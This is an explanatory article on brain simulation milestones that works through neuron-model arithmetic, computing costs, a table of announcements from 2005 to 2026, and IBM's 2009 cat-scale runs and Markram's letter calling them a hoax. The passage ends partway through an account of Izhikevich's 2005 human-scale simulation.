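# Brain simulation milestones: what was announced and what later scrutiny found

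## What a brain simulation computes, and which claims were made

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates the electrical activity of a network of model nerve cells from moment to moment. Neuroscientists use these programs to test ideas about how circuits work, and some hope eventually to reproduce a whole human brain. Since 2005, laboratories and companies have announced many of these programs, including simulations of a column of rat cortex, a cortex the size of a cat's, networks with as many cells as a human brain, and a fruit fly described in headlines as "uploaded". To support their claims, some teams reported the size of the network, some a map of real wiring, and others a completion date or a video of movement.

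The field behind these announcements is small. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a long technical survey, estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on reproducing brains in software. (One of the five co-authors, Philip Shiu, holds equity in Eon Systems, the company behind the fly.)

### Neurons, synapses and wiring

A neuron, or nerve cell, keeps a voltage across its outer membrane that is steady and negative at rest. Input from other neurons raises or lowers this voltage, and if it rises past a critical level, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike travels along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the contact points with other neurons. There it releases chemicals that raise the next cell's voltage if the synapse is excitatory and lower it if the synapse is inhibitory. A neuron's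 spikes all have roughly the same shape, so modellers mostly keep only their times.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, a fruit fly about 140,000, and the worm *C. elegans* about 300.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. Making one destroys the brain. Researchers chemically preserve the dead tissue, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph each section under an electron microscope, and trace every neuron from one section to the next using software and extensive human correction. Complete connectomes exist for the worm and the fly. The largest piece of human brain reconstructed at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole, so human-scale models must take their wiring from other sources, usually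 statistical rules or coarse brain scans. Even a perfect connectome leaves gaps, because electron microscopy reveals little about which chemicals a synapse uses or which ion channels (the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane) a cell carries, and both affect how the cell responds.

### One update step

The simplest spiking model in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It is a point neuron, meaning that it has no shape, only a voltage. The textbook chapter Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models* derives it by treating the membrane as a capacitor that stores charge, with a resistor beside it through which the charge slowly leaks:

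τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I(t)

Here u is the voltage, u_rest its resting value, I(t) the incoming current and R the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ, around 10 milliseconds for a typical neuron, sets how fast the charge leaks away. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest, more strongly the further away it is. The second term is the input. The model's only other rule is that when u reaches a threshold, the program records the time as a spike and resets u to a lower value.

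*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a fruit fly model built from a fly connectome, with one such equation for each of 127,400 neurons. The resting voltage is −52 millivolts, the threshold is −45 millivolts, and the time constant is 20 milliseconds. The model replaces R · I(t) with an input term, g, also in millivolts. Each excitatory synapse that carries a spike adds 0.275 to g, each inhibitory one subtracts the same amount, and g then decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds.

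Suppose a neuron is at rest when spikes arrive through 240 excitatory synapses at once. The input term jumps to 240 × 0.275 = 66 millivolts. The program now moves time forward by one small step, typically 0.1 milliseconds:

change in voltage = (0.1 / 20) × (66 − 0) = 0.33 millivolts

The voltage goes from −52 to −51.67. Over the same step, g loses (0.1 / 5) × 66 = 1.32 and drops to 64.68. The next step uses the new values, so the voltage rises by (0.1 / 20) × (64.68 − 0.33), or about 0.32. The voltage keeps rising and passes −45 on the thirty-first step, 3.1 milliseconds after the input arrived. The program then records a spike, resets the voltage to −52 and blocks further spikes for 2.2 milliseconds. It adds to the input terms of all the downstream neurons 1.8 milliseconds after the spike. With only 120 synapses active, the voltage would have peaked near −46.8 and leaked away without a spike.

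A point-neuron simulation consists almost entirely of this arithmetic. At 0.1 milliseconds per step, simulating one second of activity takes ten thousand updates per neuron. A popular variant, the Izhikevich model, adds a second variable for the neuron's recovery after a spike, which lets the simulated neuron fire in bursts and other patterns that the leaky version cannot produce.

### Many simple neurons or a few detailed ones

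Real neurons have branches, and a spike-like event can happen in one branch while the rest of the cell stays quiet. To capture that, a multicompartment neuron divides the cell into connected pieces, each with its own voltage. For piece k the equation is

C_k · dV_k/dt = −(ion-channel currents in piece k) + Σ_j G_kj · (V_j − V_k) + I_k

where C_k is the piece's capacitance and I_k its input. The sum runs over the neighbouring pieces j, and G_kj measures how easily current flows between the two. The channel currents usually follow the description that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out from the giant nerve fibre of the squid in 1952. The sodium current, for example, is G_Na · m³ · h · (V − E_Na), where G_Na is the largest possible sodium conductance and E_Na is the voltage at which the current changes direction. The quantities m and h lie between 0 and 1, describe how far the channels'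 gates have opened, and follow differential equations of their own. With the potassium gates included, one piece of membrane needs four variables where the leaky neuron needs one. Some models use thousands of pieces per cell. For many purposes two to five may be enough, though nobody has settled how much of this detail a faithful model needs.

Detailed neuron models need far more computation than simple ones. Zanichelli and colleagues put the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron at 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of activity, and a single Hodgkin–Huxley compartment at a few hundred to well over a thousand. A computer that performs a trillion operations per second can do a billion per millisecond. Running in real time, it could simulate 100 million simple neurons at 10 operations each, or 10,000 detailed neurons with 100 compartments each and 1,000 operations per compartment. Two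 teams with identical hardware could therefore announce networks that differ in size by a factor of ten thousand. Both network sizes are overestimates, because synapses usually need more computation than neurons do, and processors on large machines spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Three measures come up again and again in the claims.

Scale is the number of neurons and synapses in a model. It doesn't measure how they are wired or what they do, so a model with a billion neurons connected at random can have the same scale as one wired according to a connectome. "Whole brain" has no agreed meaning, but Zanichelli and colleagues use it only for models with at least 90 percent of the animal's neurons.

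The slowdown factor is computing time divided by simulated time. The computer in the example above could still run 100 million detailed neurons if its owners accepted a slowdown factor of 10,000 and waited nearly three hours for each second of simulated activity. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that Fudan University ran 86 billion simple neurons at 1/120th of natural speed for about five minutes of brain time, which works out to about ten hours of computing. A slow model can still control a simulated body, because the body's simulation can be slowed to match, but a physical robot has to be controlled in real time.

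Validation compares a model's predictions with measurements not used to build it. A modeller who adjusts parameters until the firing rates match a recording has fitted the model to that recording, and quite different sets of parameters can often fit equally well. New data help to distinguish between them. For instance, Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of their model's predictions with experiments on flies and found 91 percent consistent. Another kind of test, a benchmark called ZAPBench, provides ten seconds of recorded activity from over 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and scores a model on how well it predicts the next thirty seconds.

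### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches some of a system's outputs, whether or not it works the same way inside. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causes, at some stated level of detail. Headlines use the two terms interchangeably.

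Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the text's statistical patterns, so it can produce new entries in the writer's style and with the writer's opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory if the brain still held it, and otherwise report that it was missing. The diary holds too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, because many different brains could have produced the same pages.

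Even specialists use the term inconsistently. Schons, who led the survey, writes in his essay that language models "are not brain simulators" because their architecture differs from the brain's. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, quoted him as saying that "in a sense" they are, because they reproduce some human behaviour, though he again noted the difference in architecture. By the survey's definition, the diary model is a simulation and not an emulation. The survey also lists the minimum properties of a candidate emulation, including a complete and accurate connectome.

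### The announcements

The earliest claims date from 2005, when the Blue Brain Project began in Lausanne and the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a network with about as many neurons as a human brain. Several more followed in the past fifteen months. *China Builds World’s Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025) described Darwin Monkey, a neuromorphic machine, meaning its chips imitate spiking neurons in hardware. Eon Systems showed its fly in a simulated body in March 2026, according to *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026).

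In September 2026 the Janelia research campus released a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. Google had helped with the reconstruction, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented the map. Hobbyists soon connected it to video games and a robot. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) traced this craze to the release, and Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* covered the version that ran the shooting game Doom. A Stanford plan for a model of the human brain followed in November. The scientists expect to spend five years collecting data for the model, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out their aims.

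Quotation marks in the table enclose the wording of an announcement or a headline. The other entries in that column are paraphrases.

| Date | Who announced | Headline words | Kind of evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Blue Brain Project, Lausanne, with IBM | A column of rat cortex rebuilt on a supercomputer | Plan for a detailed reconstruction |
| 2005 | Eugene Izhikevich | A model the size of the human brain | Computing run |
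| 2007–2009 | IBM | Cortex at the scale of a mouse, a rat and then a cat | Computing runs |
| 2009 | Henry Markram, head of Blue Brain | A human brain within ten years | Dated promise |
| 2012 | University of Waterloo (Spaun) | A large-scale model of the working brain | Demonstration of behaviour |
| 2013 | Human Brain Project, European Union | A ten-year programme to simulate the human brain | Dated promise |
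| 2013 | RIKEN, Japan, with partners | The largest simulation of a neuronal network so far | Computing run |
| 2014 | OpenWorm contributors | A worm's brain in a Lego robot | Demonstration of behaviour |
| 2015 | Blue Brain Project | A digital reconstruction of a piece of rat cortex | Detailed reconstruction |
| 2021 | Yamazaki's group, Japan | A human-scale cerebellum | Computing run, with a check against an eye reflex |
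| 2023–2024 | Fudan University | "Digital Twin Brain" | Computing run, fitted to brain scans |
| 2024 | Intel and Sandia National Laboratories (Hala Point) | A machine for 1.15 billion neurons | Machine capacity |
| 2024 | Shiu and colleagues | A fly brain model that "reveals sensorimotor processing" | Controlled tests in living flies |
| 2025 | Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab (Darwin Monkey) | "World’s Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer" | Machine capacity |
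| March 2026 | Eon Systems | An "uploaded" fly | Demonstration of behaviour |
| September 2026 | Janelia and Google Research | "Mapping the complete male fruit fly brain" | Connectome, with no simulation |
| September 2026 | Hobbyists, as covered by Tom's Hardware | Engineers "immediately make it run Doom" | Demonstration of behaviour |
| November 2026 | Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, Stanford | "the world’s most detailed, high-resolution digital model of the human brain" | Plan, with five years of data collection |

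The last column is a more useful way to order this list than date or neuron count, because the kind of evidence determines what a sceptic can check. A team that reports a supercomputer run is claiming a scale and a slowdown factor, and computer scientists can confirm both without knowing any neuroscience. Whether the network behaves like a cortex has to be tested separately, however large the run. To judge a detailed reconstruction, a critic needs to know which measurements went into the model and which ones the team held back to test it. Checking a dated promise mostly means waiting for the date to pass, provided somebody wrote down what would count as keeping it.

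Films of a walking fly or a rolling robot raise a different problem, because the movement might come more from the simulated body, or from software between brain and body, than from the brain model. Experimenters can test this directly, for example by shuffling the network's connections and checking whether the behaviour persists. Sorting claims by evidence also groups those that rest on the same kind of support, even if they were made twenty years apart, so readers can check whether an objection to one applies to the others.

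## IBM's mouse, rat and cat runs, and the letter that called them a hoax

Between December 2006 and the spring of 2009, a group at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California simulated larger and larger networks of point neurons on the company's Blue Gene supercomputers. Dharmendra Modha, the computer scientist who led the group, compared the networks in size to the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, of a mouse, then a rat, then a cat. IBM announced the cat-scale result on 18 November 2009. Five days later Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led Blue Brain, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and called the result a hoax.

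### How the simulator worked

Modha (2007) explained in *FAQs and Summary* that IBM's program, C2, updates every neuron at each tick of a clock but updates a synapse only when one of the two neurons it joins has fired. His rat-scale network had about 448 billion synapses, so updating all of them every millisecond would take 448 trillion updates per simulated second. If neurons fire once a second on average, each synapse needs only two updates a second, one when the sending neuron fires and one when the receiving neuron does. That makes 896 billion updates, 500 times fewer. Updating the 55 million neurons every millisecond adds only another 55 billion.

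The program has to visit a synapse on both occasions because C2 models learning with a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Under this rule, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. Markram had done pioneering experiments on this rule in real neurons, and IBM's use of it was one of the things that annoyed him.

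Synapses still account for most of the memory, arithmetic and communication. The machine for the rat-scale run had 32,768 processors with 256 megabytes each, or 8 terabytes in total. Modha calculated that a rat-scale network could run on it in near real time if each synapse took no more than 16 bytes of storage and 175 arithmetic operations per second, and each spike message no more than 66 bytes. C2 fitted the network into memory but took nine seconds to simulate each second of activity.

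Modha calls C2's point neurons "phenomenological", meaning their equations reproduce a neuron's firing pattern without modelling the ion channels that produce it. Four fifths of the neurons are excitatory and the rest inhibitory, and spikes take 1 to 20 milliseconds to arrive. In the 2007 model, a random graph determined which neurons connected to which.

### The runs

Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, listed the whole series on the day of the cat announcement. The table's rat-scale entry comes from the conference abstract in Modha (2007), *Supercomputing 2007*. The two cat-scale rows come from Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009), *The cat is out of the bag*, which the group presented at SC09, the 2009 supercomputing conference in Portland, Oregon. One hertz (Hz) here means an average of one spike per second per neuron.

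| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Processors | Memory | Time step | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of a mouse cortex, December 2006 | 8 million | 50 billion | 4,096 | 1 TB | 1 ms | 10 at 1 Hz |
| Rat cortex, April 2007 | 55 million | 442 billion | 32,768 | 8 TB | 1 ms | 9 per Hz |
| 1% of a human cortex, March 2009 | 200 million | 2 trillion | 32,768 | 32 TB | 0.1 ms | 100 to 1,000 |
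| Cat cortex, measured wiring statistics, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | 147,456 | 144 TB | 0.1 ms | 643 per Hz |
| Cat cortex, probabilistic wiring, 2009 | 900 million | 9 trillion | 147,456 | 144 TB | 0.1 ms | 83 per Hz |

The size of each network depended on the computer's memory, and the animal names were added afterwards to describe that size. The rat run and the 1-percent-human run used the same number of processors, but the later machine had four times the memory, and its network had about four and a half times the synapses. Modha told TechNewsWorld that the team had stopped at a cat because that was the best it could do with the supercomputer available.

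The meaning of "mouse-scale" also shifted slightly. In 2007 Modha applied the term to a network of 16 million neurons, which would make the original 8 million half of mouse scale. Two years later he listed the same 8 million as 40 percent, implying a mouse cortex of 20 million neurons. The difference is minor, but a "scale" claim depends on the estimated number of neurons in the animal's cortex as well as on the size of the model.

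### What "cat-scale" counted

A network counted as cat-scale if it had as many neurons and synapses as a cat's cortex. It didn't need a cat's wiring, which nobody had then or has now. The IBM group got the wiring for its two cat-scale runs in different ways.

The run with 1.6 billion neurons used what Modha called a statistical map of connections, taken from the most detailed study then available of the circuitry within a cat's cortex. Such a map describes how strongly each type of cell, in each layer of the cortex, tends to connect to each other type. The program can then generate any number of neurons and connect them according to those tendencies. The result resembles cat cortex on average, but no individual connection in it corresponds to one in an actual cat. The model also included the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex. For the run with 900 million neurons, Ananthanarayanan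 and colleagues described the connectivity only as "probabilistic".

Neither network had the large-scale layout of a real cortex, which has areas for vision, movement and other functions, linked by long-range connections. Modha said his group was still working on dividing the model into areas and adding those connections. Part of the data was to come from BlueMatter, a method for tracing long-range connections in the human brain from magnetic resonance scans, which was the other result in the same announcement. Some coverage confused BlueMatter with the simulation. Weird Things' *ok, so maybe it’s not exactly the cat’s meow…* (2009), a blogger's sceptical reading of the paper, called the cat simulation "Blue Matter".

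The blogger was more careful about what the network did. The paper was mainly about scheduling updates on a very large machine. The simulated circuit consisted of a few types of neuron connected in loops, which the team copied across a sheet and fed with arbitrary signals. According to Weird Things, the team acknowledged in the paper's discussion that the simulation lacked the intricate details of a cortex and that its connections were a best estimate.

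IBM's demonstration film showed one such signal, a stimulus in the shape of the company's logo, spreading through the layers like a ripple. Modha warned viewers that the network was not learning the logo. He described the spread of activity as "remarkably similar" to patterns in experiments on real brains, and reported that the model alternated between active and quiet periods, as a sleeping brain does. These comparisons with biology are weak because many different networks produce waves and slow rhythms, and Modha's summary gave no measure of how close the match was or how badly a wrong model would have done.

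### Two runs in the paper, one in the press release

IBM (2009) told the press that its scientists had performed "the first near real-time cortical simulation of the brain" to exceed the scale of a cat cortex, with 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. No run in the paper had those numbers; one had more neurons but fewer synapses, and the other had slightly fewer of both.

Rounding explains most of this. The paper's full title refers to 10⁹ neurons and 10¹³ synapses, which are close to 900 million and 9 trillion. The work was part of SyNAPSE, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA to build brain-like chips, and IBM had just won another $16.1 million from it. The round figures were also attractive because a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses are exactly a thousand times the contents of the chip that IBM was planning, a comparison Modha made himself.

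The release merged two networks with different strengths, which matters more than its harmless rounding of 9 up to 10. The run with wiring statistics from a real cat was nearly eight times slower, per hertz, than the run without them. A reader of the release would naturally picture one simulation that was both biologically detailed and fast.

The same problem affects another widely repeated figure, that IBM had simulated 4.5 percent of a human cortex. Fischetti (2011), in *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain*, gives the human totals behind it as roughly 20 billion neurons and 200 trillion synapses. 900 million neurons and 9 trillion synapses are each 4.5 percent of those totals, so the figure describes the 900-million-neuron run, which had only probabilistic wiring.

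### How slow "near real-time" was

On the day of the press release, Modha wrote on his own site that the simulation ran "100 to 1,000 times slower than real-time". Further down the same page, he gave the speed as 1/83 of real time. All three descriptions refer to the same work, and how they relate depends on how often the neurons fire.

Every spike sets off thousands of synapse updates, so a busy network takes longer to compute than a quiet one. The group accordingly measured speed as seconds of computing per simulated second, per hertz of average firing rate. For the 900-million-neuron run the result was 83, so

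slowdown factor ≈ 83 × average firing rate in Hz

At an average firing rate of 1 Hz, simulating one second of activity takes 83 seconds. At 7 Hz, it takes 581 seconds, or nearly ten minutes. The range of 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time therefore corresponds to average firing rates of about 1.2 to 12 Hz.

The 1.6-billion-neuron run was much slower. In *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience*, Helias, Kunkel and colleagues (2012) put its run time at 643 seconds per simulated second for each hertz of firing rate. At that speed, one simulated second takes almost eleven minutes at 1 Hz and an hour and a quarter at 7 Hz, which is close to the firing rate in their own test networks.

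Multiplying by the firing rate is only an approximation, because neurons must be updated even when they don't fire. With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, 1.6 billion neurons need 16 trillion updates per simulated second, compared with about 18 trillion for the synapses at 1 Hz. A nearly silent network would therefore still have taken a long time to compute.

The figure "1/83 of real time" therefore applies to only one of the two runs, and only at an average of one spike per second. Modha's page left out both conditions, and so did The Register's *IBM lab builds computerized cat brain* (2009), which copied the passage almost word for word.

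The group had already used the phrase "near real-time" in 2007 for the rat-scale run, which took 9 seconds per simulated second at 1 Hz. By 2009 the model was at least nine times slower by the same measure, partly because the team had made the time step ten times finer, but IBM kept the phrase. For a simulation of this size, 83 seconds per simulated second may well have been fast. But few readers of a press release would call that near real time, and the release gave no figure that would have shown them how slow the run was.

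### How much of a synapse fits in 18 bytes

The machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, called Dawn, had 147,456 processors with one gigabyte each. In binary units that is 144 terabytes, or about 158 trillion bytes. Dividing by the number of synapses gives the most memory that each could have had:

- 158.3 trillion bytes ÷ 8.87 trillion synapses ≈ 17.8 bytes
- 158.3 trillion bytes ÷ 9 trillion synapses ≈ 17.6 bytes

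Some of this memory had to hold the neurons, the message buffers and the program, so the 2007 budget of 16 bytes per synapse still looks about right. It also fits Ananthanarayanan and colleagues' statement that their runs effectively filled the machine's memory. At 16 bytes each, the headline's 10 trillion synapses would have needed 160 trillion bytes, slightly more than Dawn had.

Sixteen bytes hold four single-precision numbers, which have to cover the address of the receiving neuron, the strength of the connection, its delay and any data the learning rule requires. That leaves no room for the synapse's location on a branch, its chemistry or its recent history in any detail. Markram's complaint about "totally trivial synapses" was harsh but understandable given this memory limit.

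### How many neurons a cat has

The IBM group assumed that a cat's cortex has almost a billion neurons and more than six trillion synapses. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, later estimated that it has only about 250 million neurons, including those in the hippocampus. They dissolved brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remained, shook the liquid to spread them evenly, and counted samples under a microscope, using a stain that marks the nuclei of neurons. The exact value is uncertain because they doubled the count from one hemisphere of one cat. But an error of a factor of four seems unlikely, since the cat's density of neurons fits the pattern of the other species in the study.

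By this count, IBM's two networks had 3.6 and 6.4 times as many neurons as a cat's cortex, so IBM had understated the comparison. Both also had more than a lion's cortex, which has 545 million. Synapses are harder to compare because this method does not count them. If a cat's cortex does have six trillion, its neurons have about 24,000 each on average, several times the 5,485 per neuron in the larger IBM network. If the six trillion came from multiplying an inflated neuron count by a typical number of synapses per neuron, the true total is lower and IBM exceeded that as well.

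The study also shows how little a neuron count reveals about an animal. A brown bear's cortex weighs about nine times as much as a cat's but has almost exactly the same number of neurons, 251 million, so a network called cat-scale for its neuron count alone could equally be called bear-scale.

Retellings also tended to drop the word "cortex". IBM did not model the same cat's cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement and had 943 million neurons, more than three quarters of the brain's total. CRN reported that IBM had replicated the cortex of "your average house cat", but titled the article *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* (2009). Two years later, Fischetti's headline in *Scientific American* still credited the company with simulating "All of the Cat Brain".

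### Markram's letter

Markram had a strong stake in the dispute. He ran Blue Brain at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne on another IBM Blue Gene, under a 2005 agreement between IBM and the school. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an extract from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, recounts how the partnership soured when Modha started a competing project inside IBM. Earlier in 2009, Markram had promised a simulated human brain within ten years. The IBM group was now announcing bigger numbers than his, also on IBM hardware, and had won a prize for them.

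Burt (2009), in *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, dates the letter to 23 November and names the addressee as Bernard Meyerson, IBM's chief technology officer. Markram also sent copies to many reporters. An online copy from June 2012 has the full text (Markram, 2012). Markram begins by reminding Meyerson of his promise to "string this guy up by the toes" after Modha's earlier statement about a mouse. He lists six numbered objections, then attacks IBM, DARPA and the prize committee. Several of the objections overlap, leaving four distinct complaints.

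IBM's model treated each neuron as a point. Markram said it lacked "99.999% of the brain", and that its neurons had no branches or detailed ion channels and used the simplest equation imaginable. He was largely right on the facts, and IBM had never claimed otherwise. In 2007 Modha had himself asked "Is it a Rat Brain?" and answered "No." He added that the work did not aim for biophysical realism and that any simulation is a kind of cartoon.

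Markram exaggerated. He offered no calculation for his 99.999 percent figure, and the equations were not the simplest possible. By 2009 C2's neurons could adapt, firing less readily after sustained activity, and its synapses reproduced the time course of four types of channel. Seung considered these neurons less realistic than Blue Brain's but more realistic than "weighted voting" units, which only add up their inputs and compare the sum with a threshold.

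In 2009 nobody could say whether the missing biology mattered. Jim Olds, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, told IEEE Spectrum for *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) that the field had no theory to identify the brain's basic unit. Olds said Markram took this unit to be the neuron, but it might be something smaller, such as the ion channels or the tiny spines on which many synapses sit. Leaving out neurons' branches is a reasonable simplification only if cognition doesn't depend on them.

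Point neurons take far less computing to simulate than detailed ones. Helias and colleagues made a rough comparison between 10,000 of Blue Brain's detailed neurons and 1.1 million point neurons, with each set running on 2,048 processor cores of a Blue Gene machine. One second of activity took about 0.13 seconds of computing per detailed neuron and about 0.00012 seconds per point neuron, a ratio of roughly a thousand. The IBM group used all of the computing this saved to make its simulations larger.

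Markram wrote that such simulations had been around for decades and that Blue Brain had run tens of millions of points only as a benchmark. He said anyone with a big enough computer could match C2 "immediately, this very second" using existing programs. He named several, starting with NEST, a free simulator widely used by neuroscientists.

This is the most testable claim in the letter, and it turned out to be wrong, at least for NEST. Helias and colleagues develop NEST and had every reason to want it to do well. In 2012, after much more work on its memory use, they ran the largest network that would fit on a little under half of a large Blue Gene/P, the same type of machine as Dawn. The network had 20 million neurons with 11,250 synapses each, or 225 billion synapses, and used 131,072 cores and 70 terabytes of memory. C2 had fit 8.87 trillion synapses into about twice the memory, storing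 57.3 synapses per kilobyte compared with NEST's 3.3.

C2 needed less memory than NEST, but it lacked NEST's double-precision numbers and its ability to mix different kinds of synapse in one network, both of which take up memory. The two programs differed much less in speed. After adjusting for synapses per core and firing rate, Helias and colleagues found NEST only about one and a half times slower. Their sharper criticism was that IBM had not released C2 or its source code, and that the published papers left out details others would need to rebuild it. As a result, nobody outside the group could easily rerun the cat-scale network or use it for neuroscience. Modha described C2 as a "tool of scientific discovery", and for such a tool this is a more serious problem than the charge of triviality.

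Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University whose team was competing with IBM in the same DARPA programme, defended the engineering at the time. He told IEEE Spectrum that he doubted other neural simulators could handle 147,000 processors or 144 terabytes. He was also impressed that the workload varied by only 0.3 percent between cores. An uneven load leaves most of the machine idle at every time step while the slowest processor finishes.

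Markram said that IBM's model was "light years away" from a cat's brain and less complex than an ant's, and that no qualified neuroscientist would disagree. Modha didn't disagree. Before the announcement he had said that the simulation was "really not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function", according to a *New York Times* item in The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009). On the day of the announcement, he joked that his simulated rat took no interest in cheese and that his simulated cat would not chase the rat. He explained that neuroscientists did not yet know how to wire up a system that thinks. IEEE Spectrum noted that he had told every journalist who interviewed him that it was a "cat-SCALE simulation", not a cat brain.

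These disclaimers are a good defence against the charge of fraud, since Modha published the most explicit of them five days before Markram wrote his letter. They are a weaker defence against the charge of misleading the public, because the press release contained none of them. It opened by announcing "significant progress" towards a computer that "simulates and emulates" the brain's abilities for sensation, perception, action, interaction and cognition, then presented the cat-scale result as the evidence. IBM claimed those abilities only for the future machine, but a reporter in a hurry could easily think the release was describing the existing one, and many did.

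Markram was therefore right that the public had formed a false belief, and he had some reason to blame IBM for it. He was wrong to call the work a hoax, because the runs took place at the sizes reported in the paper. He never mentioned "near real-time", the part of the announcement that was hardest to defend. He argued instead about biology, where IBM had already conceded most of his points in its paper and on its website.

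### What the prize was for

Markram found it "beyond belief" that the work had won the Gordon Bell Prize, and suggested that an ethics committee should have dealt with Modha instead. The prize, however, is for computing. SC09, the conference that hosted the ceremony, described the prize as a way to track yearly advances in parallel computing and, above all, to reward new ways of using supercomputers for scientific problems. The judges could award it for raw speed, low cost, or how well a program scales up.

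Ananthanarayanan and colleagues reported that C2 had nearly perfect weak scaling, meaning that its running time hardly changed when they enlarged the network and the machine together. They also reported good strong scaling, meaning that a network of fixed size ran faster on more processors. A program can scale well even if its neurons don't resemble a cat's.

IBM won in the special category, according to the citation by ACM (2009), the computing society that administers the prize. Knowledgespeak reported that a team led by David Shaw won a second special award that year for a computer built to simulate the motion of molecules, and that Markus Eisenbach's group at Oak Ridge National Laboratory won the peak performance prize for calculations on magnetic materials. The committee therefore did not rank the cat-scale run as the year's fastest computation or endorse it as neuroscience.

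Livermore also had a practical use for the run. Dawn was still being installed that spring, and a program that occupied every node and all of the memory helped Livermore find faults in the new machine, according to Berkeley Lab (2009), whose researcher Horst Simon co-wrote the paper. For this purpose, the simulation needed a very large number of synapses but no other biological detail.

### Sejnowski and Seung on both projects

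The following April, Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute in California, reviewed the dispute in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* (Sejnowski, 2010). He wrote that the two sides disagreed about what it means to model a cat's brain, and he placed their models at opposite extremes. Modha's neurons had only a cell body and simplified spikes, while Markram's had full branching trees and a wide range of ion channels. Simplifying risks discarding something essential, but a modeller who tries to include everything faces an almost endless list of details, many of them unknown.

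Sejnowski thought that the activity in both models looked more like sleep rhythms or epilepsy than like anything a cat does. Neither had senses or muscles, and both lacked parts that a cat depends on, including the cerebellum, the spinal cord and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. He still saw some value in each. Modha's work was teaching people how to program very large parallel machines, and Markram's how to combine many levels of biological detail in one model. To find out how much brain function simplified neurons lose, he suggested that the two groups compare their models directly. (Even he dropped the crucial word, telling readers that Modha's team had "written a program that simulated a cat brain". He also noted that Modha's forecast of a human-scale simulation by 2019 matched Markram's own date.)

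Seung was less even-handed, and his argument was more damaging to Markram. He thought the letter had cast doubt on the whole enterprise, including Blue Brain. He wrote that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain, and he asked why anyone should believe Markram's version. He credited Markram with realistic neurons but saw the lack of a well-defined criterion for success as a potentially fatal flaw. Blue Brain might eventually face some kind of Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the simulation from the real thing, but such a test is useful only when a model is already close to its target. It can't help researchers decide whether an early model is heading the right way.

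Seung pointed out that Blue Brain had no connectome either. Markram's team placed its synapses by a rule that assumes neurons' branches meet by chance and each contact has a certain probability of becoming a synapse. Researchers had already found exceptions to that rule, and Seung expected many more. If the wiring was wrong, realistic ion channels would not make the simulation accurate.

A defender of Blue Brain could reply that it was at least trying to measure the right things, and that better wiring could be added later, as Seung conceded. Modha could make much the same argument about what C2 might become, since his group was already planning to add distinct areas and long-range connections. In his letter, Markram listed many features that C2 lacked, but he named no test that a model of a cat's cortex ought to pass and did not show that his own model would pass one.

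## Human-scale runs and brain-scale machines since 2005

On 27 October 2005, Eugene Izhikevich, a mathematician and neuroscientist then at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, finished simulating a network of 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion (10¹⁵) synapses, roughly the size of a human brain. Simulating one second of its activity took 50 days on 27 processors, a slowdown factor of 4.3 million. The network was about sixty times larger than the one in the cat-scale run IBM announced four years later.

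### How 27 processors coped with a quadrillion synapses

Knight and Nowotny (2020), in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, put the storage for one synapse at 32 bits (4 bytes) or more. The quadrillion synapses in Izhikevich's simulation would therefore need at least 4 petabytes, or 4 million gigabytes. A grant record on Grantome describes a brain-simulation cluster from a few years after his run, which had 30 nodes with 2 gigabytes of memory each. Storing the synapses would have taken more than 60,000 such clusters.

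His program recomputed each neuron's connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them, as James Knight explained to Borfitz (2021) in *Desktop PCs Supercharged to Rival Pricey Supercomputers*. The method, now called procedural connectivity, relies on a pseudo-random number generator. This is a formula that produces a long, random-looking sequence from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence.

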